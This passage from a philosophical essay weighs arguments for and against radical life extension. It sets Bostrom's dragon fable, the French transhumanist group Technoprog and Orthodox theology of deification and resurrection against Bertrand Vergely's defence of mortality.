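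Fischer has the stronger argument on the second point. On the first, he shows that tedium is not inevitable, which is enough to answer Williams, but a pleasure such as lunch can be repeatable without being a reason to go on living. His case would be stronger if it rested on music, prayer or love, to which people devote their lives and which they do not seem to finish.

Elina Makropulos is ageless, not immortal, so her case is closer to what longevity researchers might one day offer than the word "eternity" suggests. With a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, about 74 per cent of people would live through the three hundred years that wore her out. But she can also choose to die, and does. Her story is an argument for being able to die once the desire to live has gone, but it gives no reason to die at eighty while still wanting to live.

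Williams's dilemma does not appear in the publisher's presentation or in Alliance VITA's account of Vergely's 2023 talk. Vergely would have trouble using it, because in 2020 he invited his audience to immerse themselves in the pure fact of existence, which is the same every day. If people can wonder at that repeatedly, their wonder is an excellent example of the repeatable experience Fischer was looking for.

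### The dragon

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that most praise of mortality is resignation mistaken for wisdom. In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), a dragon demands ten thousand people a day to eat. Since nobody can kill it, the kingdom organises the deliveries, and wise men explain that the arrangement is natural. When engineers propose a missile, the king's adviser on morality tells a public meeting that human beings fulfil their nature nobly only by letting the dragon eat them. A small boy whose grandmother was taken by the dragon says that the dragon is bad. The missile kills the dragon, and the king thinks of everyone who died while he delayed.

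The dragon stands for ageing, and Bostrom says that extra years of sickness would be pointless. After the dragon is defeated, the people in his story can still fall off the mountain. French writers make the same charge. De Lorgeril reports that Laurent Alexandre and the philosopher Luc Ferry attribute requests to limit innovation to an old reflex of people resigned to the human lot, and that Ferry appeals to a humanism in which humans, unlike animals, are not bound by a natural programme.

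Bostrom's fable is persuasive about why people defend death, since people do tend to find merits in what they cannot change. But its argument assumes too much, because the dragon benefits nobody, while the two sides dispute whether the death of the old benefits the young. A fairer test would be to ask whether people who had never aged would vote to start. It is hard to imagine them choosing dementia, though they might vote for more children or shorter presidencies.

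In 2001 Vergely attacked materialists for being comfortable with death and accused them of a "dictatorship of the tragic". Bostrom could almost have made the same criticism, so Vergely does not quite match the king's adviser in Bostrom's fable. But he has not answered the charge. To do so, he would have to name a good that people get from ageing and could not get in some other way with less harm, and neither his earlier books nor the three questions contain one.

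### What Technoprog asks for

The French movement's main organisation, the Association française transhumaniste, known as Technoprog, takes a milder position than the movement's slogans. Marc Roux, one of its leading figures, set out that position with Didier Coeurnelle in *Technoprog* (2016). They want public money for research on ageing, a much longer healthy life for those who choose it, and access for everyone regardless of wealth. French transhumanists often call the goal *amortalité*, a life without death from ageing, to distinguish it from immortality. The Technoprogressive Declaration, from a Paris conference in November 2014, also calls for a guaranteed income, health care and lifelong education.

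In his review for La Vie des idées (2018), Deprez describes this current as a synthesis of libertarian and conservative ideas. Its supporters adopt the libertarian claim to the widest possible individual freedom and the conservative warning that the rich might buy improvements, such as far greater intelligence, and pull further ahead. He places the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois near this current.

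Vergely's essay bears on the egalitarian part of Roux's programme, since its publisher lists equality among the passions that democrats need not give in to. But this does not answer Roux. If a long healthy life is good, it is unjust to reserve it for people who can pay, and if it is bad, the rich should not have it either. The charge of wanting to be without limits also mostly doesn't apply to him, because he asks for *amortalité* and expects people to go on dying.

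Roux asks for life extension only for volunteers, who can judge for themselves whether they would be bored. He still has to answer the argument about births, because volunteers cannot decide for everyone else that a country should have a tenth as many children.

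## How can a Christian who hopes for resurrection defend mortality?

Anyone can use the arguments about births, dictators and boredom, whatever they believe about God. But Vergely is an Orthodox Christian, which makes his position harder to understand, because Christians do not usually teach that death is good. Paul calls death the last enemy that Christ will destroy. The Book of Wisdom, which the Orthodox read as scripture, denies that God made death. As Panev recalls in *The Resurrection and its consequences*, Orthodox congregations sing at Easter that Christ is risen, "trampling down death by death". They also believe that everyone will rise bodily on the last day.

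A transhumanist can agree with Paul about the enemy and offer to help. The difficulty is that these three claims do not sit well together:

1. Death is an evil that God did not want for his creatures.
2. People ought to remove evils when they can.
3. People ought not to remove death.

An Orthodox theologian must hold that death is an evil, and without a duty to remove evils he would have no reason to build hospitals. He can still deny that any technology would remove the death Paul had in mind, or argue that removing it would mean losing too much. Vergely's theology better supports the first argument.

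### A gift that people may not seize

Orthodox hope rests on deification, or *theosis*, the teaching that God calls human beings to share in his own life and gives them that share. Athanasius, the fourth-century bishop of Alexandria, wrote that Christ "became man that we might become divine". *Godmanhood vs Mangodhood* (Gallaher, 2019) quotes the whole sentence, which ends with the promise that people will "inherit incorruption", so the gift includes a body that doesn't decay.

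Gregory Palamas, a fourteenth-century Byzantine monk and archbishop, taught that people share in God's energies, meaning his activity in the world, but never in his essence, which no creature can reach. The formula therefore does not mean that people become additional gods. The Greek Fathers often compared this sharing to iron in a fire, which glows and burns but stays iron.

According to Gallaher, several of the Fathers also thought that Adam and Eve's mistake lay more in when and how they sought what they wanted than in wanting it. For Ephrem the Syrian, a fourth-century poet, the forbidden fruit was sweet in season but bitter to anyone who picked it early. If the couple had refused the serpent, God would in time have given them infallible knowledge and immortal life. Gallaher thinks transhumanists are repeating the couple's mistake by trying to seize an inheritance before they are ready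 for it.

On this view, an Orthodox critic cannot accuse transhumanists of wanting too much, since he hopes for more than they do. Vergely accepts this, at least in *À propos du genre* (2025), the text of a talk that mainly attacks gender theory. He ends by observing that men and women today long for a life without limit, and adds that someone who lets the divine fullness live in him knows such a life. This is surprising, because earlier in the talk he complains about the Californian motto "No limit" and defends the four differences he had called protective limits in 2023.

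Vergely can be consistent if "without limit" describes how full a life is, not how long it lasts. He writes in the present tense, so a mortal person could have this unlimited life today. Like his account of wonder, this reading favours neither a short life nor a long one.

### God-man and man-god

Nineteenth-century Russian writers used two terms to mark the difference between receiving and seizing. The God-man is Christ, in whom God became human, and the man-god is a human being who makes himself divine. In Dostoevsky's novel *Demons* (1872), the engineer Kirillov announces that the man-god is coming, and when Stavrogin asks whether he means the God-man, Kirillov insists on the difference. He believes that God is only the pain of the fear of death, so that whoever kills himself without fear becomes a god, and he eventually shoots himself. Kirillov's man-god does not need endless life, and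 neither does the man-god whom the devil describes to Ivan Karamazov.

The Russian philosopher Vladimir Soloviev gave a series of lectures in 1878 on "Godmanhood", the union of the divine and the human. Sergei Bulgakov, an economist who left Marxism and became a priest, later used the contrast between Godmanhood and man-godhood to criticize modern thought. In a passage that Gallaher translates, he argues that people who deny God end up treating the world as divine and humanity as its crown. Since humanity exists only in individuals, they will look for one supreme individual to embody it, whom Bulgakov identifies as the Antichrist. Nikolai Berdyaev, another Russian philosopher, wrote that in man-godhood man perishes as well as God.

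Gallaher applies all this to transhumanism, which he says is Satanic in the literal sense. His evidence is strongest when he quotes people who talk about becoming gods, such as Ray Kurzweil, who expects human intelligence to spread through the universe until the universe wakes up. It is much weaker against Marc Roux and Technoprog, who want public money for research on ageing. Gallaher also counts Francis Bacon among the movement's ancestors, although Bacon hoped that scientists who prolonged life would be "instruments and dispensers of God's power and mercy". A scientist who sees his work that way is not seizing anything from God, and the Orthodox have venerated the physicians Cosmas and Damian for centuries.

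Vergely's *homme-Dieu* is clearly the man-god and not the God-man, since the presentation of his essay says that to consider man in his full breadth is not to make a god of him. The term is slightly awkward, because French Christians traditionally use *l'Homme-Dieu* as a title of Christ. The presentation mentions no Russian author, and the term also has a French precedent in Luc Ferry's *L'Homme-Dieu ou le sens de la vie* (1996), which is about how modern people humanise the divine and come to regard human beings as sacred. Vergely may have had Ferry's title in mind as much as Dostoevsky's phrase.

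In *À propos du genre*, Vergely writes of man's "divino-human" vocation and the "divino-humanity" of Christ, the usual French translation of Soloviev's word, but he doesn't use *homme-Dieu*. He cites Pascal, Rimbaud, Sartre, Foucault and Judith Butler there, but no Russians. He probably knows the Russian tradition anyway, because he teaches at Saint-Serge, where Bulgakov was professor of dogmatic theology until 1944. It seems safe to conclude that he shares the Russians' vocabulary and their main contrast, but it is uncertain how much he took from them directly.

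His titles also show that he takes deification seriously. *Devenir un dieu parmi les hommes* ("Becoming a God Among Men"), a book of conversations (Vergely and Chalbos, 2023), came out only two months after he lectured Alliance VITA on limits. The title of *Dieu veut des dieux* ("God Wants Gods"), which probably dates from 2021, could almost summarize Athanasius. So he believes that God wants to make people gods, but he objects to people making themselves gods.

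### From Adam's death to a changed body

With help from the tradition, it is possible to reconcile Vergely's hope of resurrection with his hostility to the perpetual body. The reconciliation goes like this:

1. God made human beings for more than their present life. Vergely says so in 2025, and it is ordinary Orthodox teaching.
2. They can go beyond themselves only with God. This is also Vergely's.
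3. Sin has damaged the present life, so anyone who prolonged it for ever would prolong the damage for ever. This comes from Irenaeus, the second-century bishop of Lyon.
4. Death stops the damage. This too comes from Irenaeus.
5. Resurrection changes the body and does not just keep it going. Paul teaches this, and Vergely says something close to it.
6. A Christian can therefore hope for the end of death and still refuse a perpetual body. This conclusion is a reconstruction.

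Vergely himself says in the talk that "it is with God and in God that man goes beyond man", and that whoever tries it without God is bound to be shattered. He thinks contemporary humanists want man's transfiguration but bring about his death. As a prediction, this needs evidence, and he mainly offers an analogy with the painter Arcimboldo, who composed faces out of fruit and vegetables. From a distance the face looks human, but there is no human being in it. The analogy illustrates his worry about robots quite well, but it has little to do with a woman whose arteries a drug has kept young, since she is made of the same things as before.

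Irenaeus identifies a benefit of dying, which Vergely's earlier books did not. In *Against Heresies* he says that God drove Adam away from the tree of life out of pity, because if Adam had gone on living as a sinner, evil would have been "interminable and irremediable". Gregory of Nazianzus repeated the thought two centuries later. On this account death is still an enemy, but God uses it to prevent something worse, as a surgeon amputates a leg to stop gangrene.

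This is the best theological argument for mortality, but it applies only to literal immortality. Ageless people would still die eventually, so their sins would end, and Irenaeus doesn't say how long a life is too long. The Book of Genesis does not help much either. Methuselah lives to 969, and his long life is not treated as an attempt to become God. A few verses later, God seems to limit human life to 120 years because people have become so wicked. Some readers, though, take the number as the time left before the flood.

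Ageless life does not compete with resurrection either, because it would only delay death. A Christian who took the treatment and died in a rockfall at 800 could still expect to rise on the last day like everyone else.

Vergely should treat the claim about a changed body more carefully. In *À propos du genre* he calls the transhumanists' body "angelic", because it would not die and could pass anywhere, and concludes that it would no longer be human. But in Luke's Gospel Jesus says that the risen can no longer die because they are equal to angels, and in John's he comes through locked doors after his resurrection. If being deathless and able to pass through doors made a body inhuman, the risen Christ would not be human, which no Orthodox theologian can accept.

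Vergely could answer that the risen Christ keeps his wounds and eats fish, so his body is the old one transformed and not a replacement. This distinction is reasonable, and other Orthodox writers rely on something like it. *Technological Eschaton Versus Cosmic Transfiguration* (2026), for example, opposes "immortality through silicon" to bodily resurrection, and Gallaher complains that transhumanists despise the body as the ancient Gnostics did. The complaint is fair against anyone who hopes to copy his mind onto a computer, but someone who wants to keep her own body for another two hundred years seems to value it.

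Vergely also says that at the resurrection people will no longer define themselves by social categories such as Greek or Jew, slave or free. This liberation, he says, goes much further than freedom from sexual roles. He attributes the underlying verse to Christ in the Acts of the Apostles, but it comes from Paul's letter to the Galatians and concerns people who have been baptised. The error does not affect his main point, that resurrection is supposed to change how people live as well as how long they live.

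### Fedorov's common task

The most serious opposition to this reconciliation comes from another Orthodox believer, Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian who held that Christians had a duty to overcome death through work and science. As Gallaher explains, Fedorov asked why the general resurrection had not followed Christ's own, and answered that God had left it to humanity as a "common task". He wanted the living to learn to control nature, stop dying, and then bring back everyone who had ever died, by gathering the scattered matter of their ancestors and settling other planets to make room for them. He read the prophecies of the end of the world as warnings, like Jonah's to Nineveh, which need not come true if people act.

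The charge of self-worship hardly applies to Fedorov, who wanted life for his dead parents and everyone else's before he wanted more of it for himself, and who thought he was obeying God. He could also appeal to a teaching his critics share, that human beings cooperate with God in perfecting creation. Even the writers who gave Vergely's side its vocabulary admired Fedorov. Dostoevsky wrote in 1878 that he had read Fedorov's ideas as if they were his own, and Soloviev at first told Fedorov he accepted the project without discussion.

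However, Soloviev soon came to think that resurrecting people in their present moral condition, still ready to devour one another, would be neither possible nor desirable. Irenaeus made the same argument, and it works better against Fedorov than against a longer life, since Fedorov wanted to abolish death altogether. Fedorov answered that the task itself would reform people, because nations busy resurrecting their ancestors would have stopped fighting. That seems optimistic, as people have quarrelled over most large common projects, including churches.

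Bulgakov also criticised the project. Dumsday, in *Sergius Bulgakov's Critique of N. F. Fedorov's Technologized Resurrection*, traces his criticism to *Unfading Light* (1917), Bulgakov's first major work of theology. Bulgakov argued, in substance, that reviving a body is not the same as resurrecting a person. In the Gospel, Jesus revived Lazarus, who presumably died again some years later. Scientists might conceivably revive others in this way, but only God can give the changed life that Paul describes.

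Bulgakov's distinction is sound, and it means that no laboratory result can threaten the Christian hope. But it does not make the research wrong. Jesus revived Lazarus, and nobody in the Gospel objects to his returning to a mortal life. An Orthodox Christian can reject Fedorov's claim that human work would accomplish the resurrection and still accept his more modest aim of keeping people from dying when possible.

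### What an unbeliever can keep

Someone who does not believe in God cannot accept most of this argument. Without God there is nobody to receive divinity from, so the contrast between receiving it and seizing it disappears. She may still agree with Vergely that some people expect from technology what their grandparents expected from religion, and that they will probably be disappointed. That is a useful caution about Kurzweil, but it gives her no reason to refuse a drug that works.

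Irenaeus's argument can be made in secular terms, since death removes tyrants. Vergely's idea that a full life is available now can also be held without religion, but he has been inconsistent about it. He earlier disputed Rimbaud's sentence "true life is absent", but in the 2025 talk he quotes it with approval, meaning that true life is absent from a world cut off from heaven. A reader without religion can accept only his earlier view.

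More importantly, declining ageless life is a different choice for a believer than for an unbeliever. The believer gives up some centuries on earth but expects something better after death, whichever he chooses. The unbeliever gives up those centuries with no such expectation. Vergely is therefore asking her to make a much larger sacrifice than he would be making himself, and his theology cannot compensate her unless she comes to believe it.
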